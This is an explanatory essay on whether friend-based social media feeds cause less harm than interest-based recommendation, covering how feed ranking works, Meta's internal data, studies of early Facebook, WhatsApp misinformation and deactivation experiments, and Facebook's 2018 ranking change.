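# Do friend-based social media feeds do less harm than interest-based recommendation?

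## How friend-based and interest-based feeds work

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that an app such as Facebook, Instagram or TikTok shows when someone opens it. The two main types are friend-based and interest-based. A friend-based feed shows posts from people and accounts the user has chosen to connect with. An interest-based feed shows posts the platform's software predicts the user will watch, whoever made them. Facebook and Instagram began with friend-based feeds. TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, built its main feed on predicted interest, and the older apps have since moved toward that approach.

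Many critics of social media think the move from friend-based to interest-based feeds was a change for the worse. They argue that people know their friends, that friends' posts run out, and that nobody has to be shocking to get a friend's or relative's attention. But false claims can spread easily among people who trust one another, and friends tend to be alike, including in their politics, a tendency sociologists call homophily. The two kinds of feed also differ in more than whose posts they show, so they are hard to compare without first separating those differences.

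### From candidate pool to ordered list

Laura Edelson, Frances Haugen and Damon McCoy, in a paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, find the same three stages in the feeds of X, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. Software first narrows everything on the platform to a candidate pool, which may contain hundreds or hundreds of thousands of posts that the user could see. A model then scores each candidate. Finally, the software sorts the posts by score and adjusts the result, spacing out posts by the same author and inserting advertisements.

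Platforms score a post by predicting how a user will respond to it. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that the model bases this prediction on how similar users responded to similar posts. Platforms judge which users are similar by whom they follow and talk to, their age, language and location, and most of all their past behavior. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves more than half a million records of videos watched or skipped.

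From such records the model estimates the chance that a user will like a given post, comment on it, reshare it or watch it to the end. A generic score combines those chances:

score(u, p) = c(u, a) × Σₖ wₖ · Pₖ(u, p)

Here u is the user, p is the post and a is its author. Pₖ is the predicted probability that the user takes action k, and wₖ is the weight that the platform's staff give to that action. The factor c represents closeness and rises with how often the user interacts with the author. Facebook adopted a score of this form in 2018, while YouTube ranks mainly by how long it expects someone to watch. Ordering posts by any such prediction is called engagement ranking.

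Suppose a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement, with a like worth 1 point and a comment worth 10. A woman has a 40% chance of liking her sister's holiday photo and a 10% chance of commenting on it, so the photo scores 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 points. She has a 5% chance of liking a former classmate's angry complaint about a school closure and a 20% chance of commenting on it, so the complaint scores 0.05 + 2.0 = 2.05 points and ranks first. If the feed also multiplies each score by a closeness factor, 1 for the sister and 0.5 for the classmate, the complaint drops to about 1.0 and the photo ranks first.

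Adding two more invented posts shows how much depends on the rule. The places in brackets give the order that each rule would produce.

| Post | Age | Closeness | Predicted watch time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sister's holiday photo | 5 hours (3rd) | 1.0 (1st) | 6 seconds (4th) |
| Former classmate's complaint | 10 minutes (1st) | 0.5 (3rd) | 25 seconds (2nd) |
| Clip from a football club she follows | 2 hours (2nd) | 0.6 (2nd) | 18 seconds (3rd) |
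| Stranger's cooking video | 3 days (4th) | 0.1 (4th) | 41 seconds (1st) |

A feed limited to accounts she follows would leave out the cooking video altogether, whatever the ordering rule.

Order matters because people rarely reach the end of their feeds. Instagram reported that in 2016, before it began ranking, users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds. Predictions of whether a user will engage with any one post are weak. Narayanan notes that users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and with a little over 5% on TikTok. The predictions work in aggregate, across many users and posts. Recent systems also do more than score posts one at a time. In the third quarter of 2026, Instagram's new model for Reels, its short videos, ranked whole sequences of clips together. *Meta offers insights on individual platform growth* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that this and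 other changes, including richer signals about watch time, raised time spent on Reels by more than 4%.

### Social graph and interest graph

A social graph is the network of a user's friends, contacts and followed accounts. An interest graph is a model of what the user likes, which software infers from behaviour such as watch time. The technology writer Eugene Wei argues in *And You Will Know Us by the Company We Keep* (2021) that Facebook, Twitter and Instagram were "approximating an interest graph using a social graph". The platforms asked users whom they knew or admired and used the answers to predict what they wanted to see. This works poorly because a reader may enjoy someone's views on Apple but not the same person's baseball commentary, and most people don't unfollow anyone because it is awkward. In Wei's account, TikTok instead tries each new video on a few hundred viewers, drops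 the ones that do poorly, and matches the rest to users by taste, so users don't need to follow anyone.

Narayanan describes three models of how platforms distribute posts. In the subscription model, a user sees what the accounts she follows have posted. In the network model, she also sees posts those accounts share, so a post can spread far beyond its author's followers. In the algorithmic model, the platform shows her whatever it predicts she will engage with, whether or not she is connected to the accounts that posted it. Platforms have moved through these models in that order over two decades, though almost all mix them.

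A feed full of strangers' posts may still depend a good deal on the user's friends. The social graph can determine whose posts enter the candidate pool, but it can also inform the predictions and supply the closeness factor in the score. X's main feed, for instance, takes half its candidates from accounts the user has not opted to see, yet Edelson and colleagues list the user's network and her interactions within it as its two most important ranking signals.

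### Pool and order

Two of these choices, whose posts may appear and in what order, sort most feeds into a grid. Posts from accounts the user has befriended or followed are called connected content, and posts the platform recommends from anyone else are called unconnected content.

| | Ordered by time | Ordered by predicted engagement |
|---|---|---|
| **Connected accounts only** | Chronological feed: Twitter until 2016 | Instagram after it began ranking posts and before it added recommendations |
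| **Anyone** | A live list of all public posts on a topic; rare as a main feed | TikTok's For You feed, Instagram Reels |

Public debate tends to compare a chronological feed of friends' posts with a ranked feed of strangers' posts. An experiment that moves people from one to the other changes both whose posts they see and how those posts are ordered. If people then see more false claims or spend less time on the app, either change could be the reason, and the experiment alone isn't enough to tell which.

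The label "predicted engagement" also covers goals that can conflict. Edelson and colleagues distinguish high-intensity use, in which people comment, react and reshare, from low-intensity use, in which they mostly watch. A feed tuned for comments may favour posts that start arguments, while one tuned for watch time may favour a long, soothing video about restoring furniture. Both kinds of feed belong in the right-hand column.

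Facebook and Twitter began without a reshare button, and adding one let strangers' posts into feeds made up entirely of connected accounts. When a friend reshares a post by someone the viewer neither follows nor is friends with, the viewer receives a deep reshare. Chronological feeds can contain many of these. Reshares also make a post's reach hard to control. In a simulation by Narayanan, making users 10% less likely to see a post barely changed how far it spread, while making them 20% less likely reduced its reach tenfold. The exact thresholds are artefacts of a simplified model, but they illustrate how a small change in ranking can have a large effect on how far a post spreads.

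Designers can add infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications to any of these feeds. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the reader reaches the bottom, autoplay starts the next video automatically, and notifications prompt people to return to the app. These features may matter as much for compulsive use as the choice of posts does. Their effects can also reverse over time. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

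### How far feeds have moved from friends

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in FTC v. Meta cites internal Meta data showing that in January 2025 Americans spent 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Over two years, that share had fallen by almost a quarter on Facebook and by more than a third on Instagram. The share of time spent on Reels, which consist entirely of unconnected content, had more than doubled on Facebook and more than tripled on Instagram. On TikTok, people spent over 70% of their time on the For You feed. The Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, had accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of holding a monopoly in "personal social networking". It lost the case in November 2025, partly because people no longer used the apps much for that purpose.

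When counted by posts seen rather than minutes spent, friends' original posts made up less than 15% of Facebook's main feed. Another internal count put the figure at 25%, possibly because it included friends' reshares. On Instagram's main feed, the share was 5%.

Newer data suggest that the decline in friends' posts on Facebook's main feed has at least paused. In Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), friends' posts supplied 19.2% of US views in the first quarter of 2026 and 20.2% in the second, while unconnected posts fell from 39.0% to 36.6%. Groups and followed public accounts made up most of the rest. These percentages are not comparable with the court's 17%. They leave out everything people watch elsewhere in the app, and a post counts as viewed once it appears on screen, so a photo that someone scrolls past counts as much as a three-minute video. When a post fits more than one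 category, Meta's companion guide gives priority to recommended content. Instagram is still moving towards video. PPC Land's *Meta apps lose 5% of downloads* reports an estimate by the market research firm Sensor Tower that Reels took 51% of users' time in the second quarter of 2026, up six points in a year. Meta's internal data had already put Reels above half of American users' time in January 2025, so the exact share is uncertain, though it is rising.

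Ranking only partly explains why friends' posts make up less of the feed. People post less in public and send more to individual friends and group chats, and Meta's staff wrote of running out of friends' posts to show. The feed figures don't include what friends now say in messages instead. Old friend lists had also become outdated, while faster mobile networks and better prediction made strangers' videos more attractive.

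In one Meta experiment, Facebook raised the amount of friends' content by 20% for some people and cut it by 20% for others, and time on the app hardly changed for either group. In another, Instagram withheld Reels from a control group, and users who had Reels spent almost 50% more time in the app and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. In surveys, people said they wanted more content from their friends, but the court gave more weight to their behavior.

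That may be the right reading for a competition case, but it is much weaker as evidence about harm. Compulsive use raises time spent just as enjoyment does, so a jump of nearly half in minutes could reflect either. The friends experiment also tested only a mild change, since where friends supply a quarter of the posts, a 20% increase adds five friend posts in every hundred.

### Measuring the four harms

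Researchers measure how often people see **false information**, whether they click on it or share it, and whether they believe it. Exposure is the easiest to measure. Researchers usually list untrustworthy sources, meaning pages, groups, accounts or websites that repeatedly publish false claims, and calculate what share of a person's feed comes from them. The definition of an untrustworthy source varies between studies. This method can mismeasure false information in friend-based feeds because it counts an accurate post from a listed website and misses a false rumour that a relative wrote. Surveys that ask people to judge whether statements are true avoid that problem but cover only a few claims.

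Compulsive use is use that people continue against their own wish or intention. Researchers often use time on the app as a stand-in, which has the weakness already described. Questionnaires measure compulsive use more directly. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, for example, has six questions about experiences such as failed attempts to cut down and restlessness when unable to use social media, with answers from "very rarely" to "very often". Researchers can also compare how long people mean to spend on an app with how long they do spend, or see whether they will accept a limit on their own use. Based on Narayanan's account of feedback signals, engagement ranking might increase compulsive use because watch time records quick, automatic reactions. A user may linger on an angry video and later regret watching it.

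Polarization has two common meanings. Issue polarization is the distance between people's positions on policy. Affective polarization is the gap between a person's feelings towards their own political side and towards the other. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other party 20 has a gap of 60. The gap can shrink because people warm to their opponents or because they cool towards their own side, so good studies report both ratings.

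Wellbeing studies mostly rely on self-reported happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and symptoms of depression, and many combine these measures into one index. Answers depend on whether the question is about this moment or the past month, and participants who know that an experiment has changed their feeds may answer differently because of it.

To compare results across such different scales, researchers convert them into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. They divide the difference between the treated and control groups' average scores by the standard deviation. If thermometer gaps have a standard deviation of 25 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is 2.5 points. An effect this small would move a person from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 54th percentile.

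An average effect near zero can hide a large effect on a few people, such as heavy users or teenagers. Experiments also compare people who had a given feed with people who didn't. This comparison works only if one group's feed doesn't affect the other group, and Narayanan points out that harms to institutions break this assumption. If a feed design degrades journalism or elections, it does so for the control group too, and the measured difference between the groups could be zero however large the sample.

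## Networks of personal contacts: early Facebook and WhatsApp

Facebook in its first two and a half years and WhatsApp's chats today are about as close as mass platforms get to pure networks of personal contacts. Early Facebook was a directory of fellow students with no feed, and WhatsApp delivers messages in private chats and groups without ranking them. Researchers have tied early Facebook to worse mental health among students and WhatsApp to the spread of false rumours, even though both services should be fairly harmless if strangers' posts and engagement ranking cause most of the harm.

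### Facebook before it had a feed

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004. Students could fill in a profile and add friends, but they had to visit a classmate's page to see what that classmate was doing. The company admitted colleges in batches, checking each student's college email address, and did not open to the public until September 2006. By September 2005 the first 100 colleges had on average 86 accounts for every 100 undergraduates, and early in 2006 nearly three-quarters of users logged in at least once a day.

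Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used this staggered arrival as a natural experiment. They compared the change in students' mental health after Facebook reached a college with the change over the same period at colleges that didn't have it yet, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose the average score on a scale of poor mental health rises from 0.20 to 0.35 at a college that gains Facebook, and from 0.10 to 0.16 at one still without it. The estimated effect of Facebook is the difference between the two rises, 0.15 minus 0.06, or 0.09.

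With many colleges and many surveys, the same calculation becomes a regression:

Y(i, c, t) = α(c) + δ(t) + β × Facebook(c, t) + controls + error

Y is the score of student i at college c in survey wave t. The term α(c) accounts for lasting differences between colleges, such as a more stressful workload, and δ(t) accounts for anything that affected all students at once, such as a recession. Facebook(c, t) is 1 if the college had access by wave t and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of Facebook. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without Facebook, scores at the different colleges would have changed by the same amount.

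The scores came from the National College Health Assessment, a twice-yearly survey of US students. The study had more than 430,000 responses from 17 waves between 2000 and 2008, and the dates Facebook reached 775 colleges, with most dates recovered from archived copies of Facebook's front page. It used every question about a student's recent mental health, including whether the student had felt hopeless or too depressed to function, had suffered from anxiety or an eating disorder, or was taking antidepressants. It coded each answer so that higher meant worse, put all the questions on the same scale, averaged them with equal weights and standardized the result.

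Facebook's arrival raised this index of poor mental health by 0.085 SD, enough to move the median student to about the 53rd percentile. That corresponds to an estimated increase of 2 percentage points, from a base of 25%, in the share of students with depression on a standard screening questionnaire. The effect is about 22% as large as that of losing a job on mental health. The effect was larger among students whose age, gender and other fixed traits predicted a higher risk of mental illness, and those students also became more likely to receive a diagnosis, therapy or antidepressants.

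The survey had no question about Facebook use, so the estimate covers everyone at a college with access, including the 15% or so who never joined. It therefore measures what happens when a whole community adopts a network, including effects that pass between friends, which experiments on scattered individuals miss.

The study also estimates that Facebook could account for about 24% of the rise in severe depression among college students between 2000 and 2019. That figure deserves little weight because it assumes that the effect stayed constant for 15 years and did not build up with exposure, while the study's own results suggest that it did. A further analysis compared students at the same college in the same survey wave who had had access to Facebook for different lengths of time. In early 2006, for example, a Harvard first-year had had access for one full semester and a senior for more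 than three. Mental health was worse the longer students had had access.

The main weakness is that colleges did not receive Facebook at random. Elite universities got it first, and many community colleges got it last. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that students in the first group already had worse mental health before Facebook existed, by a margin about as large as the estimated effect. Groups that differ this much at the start may also change differently over time for reasons unrelated to Facebook. The result also depends on including both the first and last groups. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD with a standard error of 0.040 and is no longer statistically significant.

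Braghieri and colleagues replied that leaving out the first group would understate the effect, because those students were at higher risk and had Facebook longest. Eckles, who has worked for both Facebook and Twitter, answered that their higher baseline risk is a reason to trust the parallel trends assumption less. The same-college analysis largely avoids this dispute because it never compares Harvard with a community college. However, seniors and first-years may differ in other ways. The evidence favours a small harmful effect, but the headline estimate relies heavily on comparing very different institutions.

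### Comparison with classmates

Braghieri and colleagues think that unfavourable social comparison was the main cause. People post a flattering selection of their lives, and viewers who take it as typical will rank themselves too low, so most people can come away feeling below average. If students judged their own standing accurately, about half would learn that they were doing better than the typical classmate, and comparison need not make them feel worse on average.

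Consistent with this account, Facebook did more harm to students who were likely to compare unfavorably with their peers, especially those who lived off campus and missed much of campus social life, and those with credit-card debt. The estimates also suggested greater harm to students outside fraternities and sororities, students with jobs and overweight students, though less clearly.

Facebook also led students to think their classmates drank more, though students' own reported drinking barely changed. Their guesses about the typical student became no more accurate, and on one measure became less accurate. Their beliefs about drug use did not change, which makes sense because Facebook profiles often referred to alcohol but rarely showed drug use.

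These findings don't prove that comparison made anyone depressed. Off-campus and indebted students may have suffered more for other reasons, and misjudging how much classmates drink is very different from being depressed. The study found little support for the main rival explanation, that Facebook was a distraction. The share of students who reported the internet or computer games as a problem rose by about 5%, which was not statistically significant. This weak evidence is also all the study has on compulsive use.

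If comparison caused the harm, friend-based networks may carry more of this risk than a feed of strangers. Seeing a party across the street that you weren't invited to may hurt more than seeing a celebrity's holiday. Braghieri and colleagues allow that a larger and more varied audience could dilute comparison by replacing classmates with a broader reference group. They also think later changes may have made comparison worse, because a ranked feed now brings news of friends to people's phones without them looking for it. The college data cannot show whether friend-based networks are riskier, because no student in 2005 had an interest-based feed to use instead.

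### Forwarding on WhatsApp

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, carries messages in one-to-one chats and groups. Users see what their contacts and fellow group members send, and no model ranks those messages by predicted engagement. A message travels further only when someone forwards it to another chat.

Forwarding a message is like resharing a post with the author's name removed. The Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP) at New York University explains in *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps...* that the most viral content passes between chats almost anonymously, with no data about its origin. Most of it is images, video and audio, which are easier to pass on than articles. A woman may see her cousin's name above a video that the cousin got from a football group, where someone had posted it after receiving it from a colleague. She trusts her cousin, who doesn't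 know who made the video.

Encryption hides the messages from WhatsApp as well. Meta's *How WhatsApp Is Fighting Misinformation in Brazil* (2018) explains that the company can't give police users' messages. WhatsApp therefore can't check whether a video is false and rank it lower, as Facebook can, and researchers can't sample what people see. Many researchers instead use tiplines, phone numbers to which users send messages they want checked. For *Analyzing Misinformation Claims During the 2022 Brazilian General Election on WhatsApp, Twitter, and Kwai* (2024), Hale, Belisario and colleagues worked with the electoral authority and three fact-checking organizations to collect claims sent to tiplines. Tipline messages show what people doubted enough to report, which may differ from what they believed without question.

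During Brazil's 2018 election, the fact-checking project Comprova gathered a large archive in this way. *What 100,000 WhatsApp messages reveal about misinformation in Brazil* (Burgos) describes its typical false message as a real picture of electronic ballot boxes, taken out of context and passed off as evidence of fraud. A captioned picture like this can spread without an algorithm or a famous account if people are willing to pass it on.

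WhatsApp groups often include people whom a user has never met. *Don't talk to strangers* surveyed the same Brazilian internet users twice and found that people who belonged to groups with strangers became more misinformed about COVID-19 over time. So did supporters of President Jair Bolsonaro and people who used right-wing news sources. Using WhatsApp for news was not linked to becoming more misinformed overall, but among Bolsonaro's supporters it was linked to growing and persistent false beliefs. These are correlations, and people who join political groups full of strangers may already be receptive to the claims that circulate there. Still, they suggest that groups extending well beyond close contacts are more dangerous than messages from close contacts.

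The evidence from India is similar. Kiran Garimella and Dean Eckles examined images from politically oriented WhatsApp groups before the 2019 national election and found that about 13% were known misinformation (*Images and misinformation in political groups*, 2020). Private family chats may be quite different. VoxDev, a website on development economics, reports that WhatsApp groups in India can improve voters' knowledge, though they may also polarize political preferences.

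In July 2018, after rumours about child kidnappers led to mob killings in India, WhatsApp restricted forwarding. Users in India could forward a message to only five chats at once, compared with 20 elsewhere, and WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit worldwide in January 2019. In April 2020 it set a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already passed through a long chain of people.

In principle, forwarding limits can have a large effect. If someone in every chat forwarded a message to 20 new chats, it would reach 8,000 chats at the third step, compared with 125 if the limit were five. But the limit applies to each act of forwarding, so a determined user can forward the same message again to more chats, and a single chat may be a group of several hundred people.

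WhatsApp reported that the 2019 limit cut forwarding by 25% worldwide, and that the 2020 limit cut the number of highly forwarded messages by 70%. These figures have no control group and cover all messages, not just false ones. In *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?* (2019), Philipe Melo and colleagues simulated the five-chat limit using WhatsApp data from Brazil, India and Indonesia. The limit slowed messages considerably but did not stop the most viral ones from spreading through public groups. Such a delay gives fact-checkers time to respond, but neither WhatsApp's figures nor the simulation shows whether fewer people believed false claims.

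An experiment before Brazil's 2022 presidential election came closer to answering that question. Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, recruited more than 700 WhatsApp users and randomly assigned some to turn off automatic downloads of images, video and audio for three weeks. This group could still read text, but the researchers told them not to open media manually and checked that they complied. A few days after the election, all participants answered questions about rumours and news stories that had circulated during the campaign.

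Participants without automatic media recalled seeing fewer false rumours, by 0.38 SD. They also recalled fewer true headlines, but that drop was much smaller. On average, they were no better at telling whether the rumours were false. Polarization and wellbeing did not change either.

The average combines two opposite effects. Among people who went without media, those who had previously received political content on WhatsApp several times a day became better at recognizing false rumours, while those who had rarely received any became worse. The change removed a steady supply of rumours for the first group, but it is less clear why the second group became worse.

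The experiment found no clear reduction in false beliefs, but three weeks may be too short to change what people think about a heated election, and someone who has missed a rumour can still guess wrongly when a survey presents it. The experiment was also too small to detect modest effects, such as a 0.05 SD change in wellbeing. With about 350 people in each group, the margin of error would be roughly ±0.15 SD before any statistical adjustment. The finding on exposure is much firmer. A network without ranking or recommendations delivered many false rumours, mostly in media that people had passed on.

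### Leaving Facebook or Instagram

The largest experiments on wellbeing paid people to stop using a platform altogether. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) had Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*). People who deactivated reported higher wellbeing. They spent less time online and more time watching television alone and socializing with friends and family. They also knew less about the news and were less polarized on issues, by 0.10 SD. Affective polarization fell by 0.06 SD, which was not statistically significant.

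After the payments ended, the people who had been paid to stay off Facebook kept using it much less than the control group, and they put a lower price on access to it. This is some of the best available evidence on compulsive use, because it is based on what people did when they were free to return. It suggests that part of their earlier use was a habit they did not much value once they had broken it. But they may also have found new ways to spend the time, or lost touch with what was happening on the site.

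A much larger team, including researchers at Meta, repeated the experiment before the 2020 presidential election (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*). They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the app, and offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off it for six weeks. The rest received $25 to stay off for only the first week, so that everyone deactivated and fewer people would guess what answers the researchers expected. The study therefore compares six weeks off the app with one week off.

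On a typical day in the last five weeks, 15–20% of the people paid to stay off the app still used it, compared with about 90% of the control group. The researchers corrected for this, so their estimates describe the effect of staying off. They also used a stricter threshold for statistical significance, because they tested 61 outcomes and some would pass an ordinary test by chance. The table gives the main results under that threshold. The row on emotional state comes from a separate paper on the same experiment, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025).

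| Outcome | Six weeks off Facebook | Six weeks off Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional state (happiness, depression and anxiety) | 0.060 SD better | 0.041 SD better, not significant |
| Overall political knowledge | 0.033 SD lower, not significant | Close to zero |
| Affective polarization | 0.031 SD lower, not significant | 0.030 SD lower, not significant |
| Political participation | 0.167 SD lower | 0.090 SD lower |

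People who left Facebook were worse at telling real news events from invented ones, by 0.098 SD, but slightly better at telling true statements from false claims that were circulating, by 0.042 SD, though the second result missed the stricter threshold. In particular, they were less likely to believe the false claims that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots, that Joe Biden was a paedophile, and that Hunter Biden's laptop proved his father had taken bribes. Facebook therefore seems to have given its users both more news and more falsehoods. The Brazilian experiment found the same trade-off on a network with no feed, so it is hard to attribute to ranking alone.

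The 2020 experiment is a useful corrective to the 2018 one on polarization, because it was about ten times as large and ruled out effects on issue polarization larger than 0.04 SD in either direction. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because dropping one source matters less during a presidential campaign, when politics fills every other channel, than before a midterm, or because the experiments asked about different issues. Small effects could still add up. Affective polarization in the US has grown by about 0.021 SD a year since 1978, so a true reduction of 0.03 SD would undo roughly a year and a half of that growth, but the experiment can't show whether the reduction is real.

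Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state slightly, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. Allcott and colleagues compare this gain with the effect of psychological interventions such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness training, which improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD, more than four times as much. Seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week found larger effects, about 0.11 SD on average, but most had far fewer participants and gave less precise estimates.

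Leaving Instagram improved the emotional state of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 SD, while no other age and gender group showed a clear gain. The gain from leaving Facebook came mainly from people aged 35 and over. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance, and when many subgroups are tested, some can stand out by chance. The result for young women deserves more weight than most because many people already suspected that Instagram affected them in particular.

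Any gain from leaving Facebook or Instagram depends on what people do instead. On phones where participants allowed tracking, three-quarters of the time freed from Facebook and all of the time freed from Instagram went to other apps, including TikTok, YouTube, Twitter and Snapchat. The experiment therefore compared Facebook or Instagram with a mixture of other social media, web browsing and, for Facebook users, a few more minutes offline. If those alternatives were also bad for people, the results would understate the harm of social media as a whole. This is another reason the results are better evidence about differences between apps than about screen time.

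The 2020 experiments cannot show whether friends' posts, recommended posts, advertisements or ranking caused the harm, because people who deactivated lost all of them together. A feed made up only of friends' posts might have done less harm than Facebook did, or more. The experiments also missed effects that work through other people, which the college study captured, because participants left while their friends stayed. The college estimate of 0.085 SD is about 40% larger than the 2020 estimate for Facebook, but this may be because the college sample was younger, because whole campuses adopted the site, or because the site had changed greatly by 2020. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited took part, and those who did were more liberal and more politically engaged than most users. Statistical weights corrected for the differences the researchers could observe.

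### Messages from friends and passive scrolling

Small average effects could also arise if some uses help and others hurt. According to a long-standing hypothesis, active use, such as writing to friends, improves wellbeing, and passive use, such as scrolling past other people's posts, lowers it. Mark Zuckerberg relied on a version of this hypothesis when he presented Facebook's 2018 shift towards friends and family.

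Philippe Verduyn and colleagues provided some of the best-known evidence in *Passive Facebook Usage Undermines Affective Well-being* (2015). In a laboratory, they had some participants only look at Facebook and others post and comment. Those who only looked felt worse later on. In a second study, they surveyed people repeatedly during their daily lives. Passive use again preceded lower mood, and envy appeared to explain the link, which fits the account of social comparison at US colleges.

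In *The Relationship Between Facebook Use and Well-Being Depends on Communication Type and Tie Strength* (2016), Moira Burke and Robert Kraut linked 1,910 users' answers about their wellbeing to Facebook's records of what those users had done on the site. Wellbeing improved among people who received comments and messages that close friends had written for them personally. Seeing posts that friends had written for a general audience was not associated with improvement, and neither was receiving likes. The study was correlational, and Burke worked for Facebook. If the finding holds, friend-based feeds may do little to improve wellbeing, because most of the posts in them are written for a general audience.

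*The associations of active and passive social media use with well-being* (2022), by Patti Valkenburg and colleagues, reviewed 40 survey studies and found that most did not support the hypothesis. The studies measured active and passive use in 36 different ways, which makes their results hard to combine. The categories are also crude, since posting an insult counts as active use and reading a sister's good news counts as passive use. Valkenburg and colleagues argue that researchers should look at what a message contains, who sent it and who received it, none of which can be learned from the time spent on each kind of use.

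The deactivation experiments are only weak evidence for the hypothesis. People who gave up Facebook or Instagram in 2020 lost the feed but could still write to friends on Messenger and WhatsApp. Those who left Facebook felt slightly better, which fits the hypothesis. But the result would fit equally well if some other part of Facebook, such as its political posts or strangers' comments, had been making people feel worse.

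## Facebook's 2018 shift towards friends and family

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its main feed, the News Feed, would give priority to "meaningful social interactions" between friends, family and members of the same groups. The feed had filled up with video and news, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he was changing it for the sake of people's wellbeing. The change is a poor test of whether friend-based feeds do less harm, because Facebook gave more weight to comments and reshares at the same time as it gave more weight to close relationships. Staff soon warned that the feed was getting angrier, and researchers still disagree about which of these changes was to blame.

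### Why Facebook changed the feed

Zuckerberg told product managers to focus on helping people interact with friends and family instead of helping them find relevant content. He cited the research on active and passive use, counting video as passive, and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

Facebook also had a business reason for the change. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal investigation, Hagey and Horwitz cite internal documents showing that likes, comments and reshares fell through 2017. Original posts, such as a photo and a few lines about a dog that had died, had been falling for years despite Facebook's efforts to stop the decline. Staff feared that people would eventually leave. One data scientist later wrote that the company "never really figured out why metrics declined", though its teams suspected that professional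 content, especially video, was crowding out posts by ordinary people.

The two reasons are compatible, and one employee linked them in a training video by saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But to measure wellbeing, Facebook needed to know whether people felt better, while it could measure engagement by counting comments. It built its new system around counts of this kind.

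### The point system

Facebook staff put together the first version of the 2018 change in little over a month. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* (CNN Business) that they surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. Staff also ran experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. They used these findings to build a scale for the different kinds of feedback.

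| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare with no added text | 5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least about five different words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Accepting an event invitation earned 15 points according to Metz, but 30 according to Hagey and Horwitz. Facebook then multiplied the total by a figure that depended on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 if they were only members of the same group and 0.3 if they were strangers.

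Facebook designed the feed to produce as many of these points as possible. Suppose, for illustration, that it ranked each post by its expected points. A man has a 30% chance of liking his cousin's photo and a 2% chance of writing a significant comment on it, so the photo scores 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9. A friend has shared an angry political link. The man has a 5% chance of liking it, a 6% chance of writing a significant comment and a 4% chance of resharing it without comment, so the link scores 0.05 + 1.8 + 0.2 = 2.05. Even if the feed doubled the photo's score because it came from his cousin, the photo would score 1.8 and still rank below the link.

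The discount for strangers could change that result. If a stranger had posted the link, multiplying by 0.3 would cut its score to about 0.6 and the photo would rank higher. But when a friend shares the link, the man's comment counts as an interaction between friends and the discount doesn't apply. Weighting by closeness can therefore favour posts from friends without favouring what friends write themselves.

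The surveys did not clearly support these weights. People told Facebook that whom they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. Many also placed little value on reshares of their posts, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends. Yet a reshare with a few added words earned 30 points, as much as a thoughtful comment. Jenna Burrell, research director at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out to Metz that the document mentions no questions about the content of posts or comments. Under these weights, an abusive comment earned as many points as a sympathetic one of the same length.

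Facebook adjusted the scale several times. Staff cut the "angry" reaction from 5 points to 1.5, and in 2020 they planned to cut it to zero.

### What Facebook's staff found

According to one memo that Hagey and Horwitz describe, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy than material from more distant acquaintances, and users found them more meaningful. This is the most direct evidence in this episode that friends' posts do less harm. But the reporters don't give figures from the memo or explain how staff judged trustworthiness. They add that the effects of weighting comments and reshares outweighed these benefits.

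In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, told Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals struggled. One list mocking things white people say had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook traffic, so it had an interest in the matter, but Facebook's own researchers found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers. This correlation doesn't show that either caused the other, because a shocking story may attract both clicks and angry comments.

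Political parties complained too. In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints. Parties have a motive to blame Facebook for their own attacks, and Spain was in a bitter conflict over Catalan independence. Still, if the parties were right, the harm may have spread beyond the feed, since a party that writes nastier posts to rank higher on Facebook may also campaign more nastily elsewhere.

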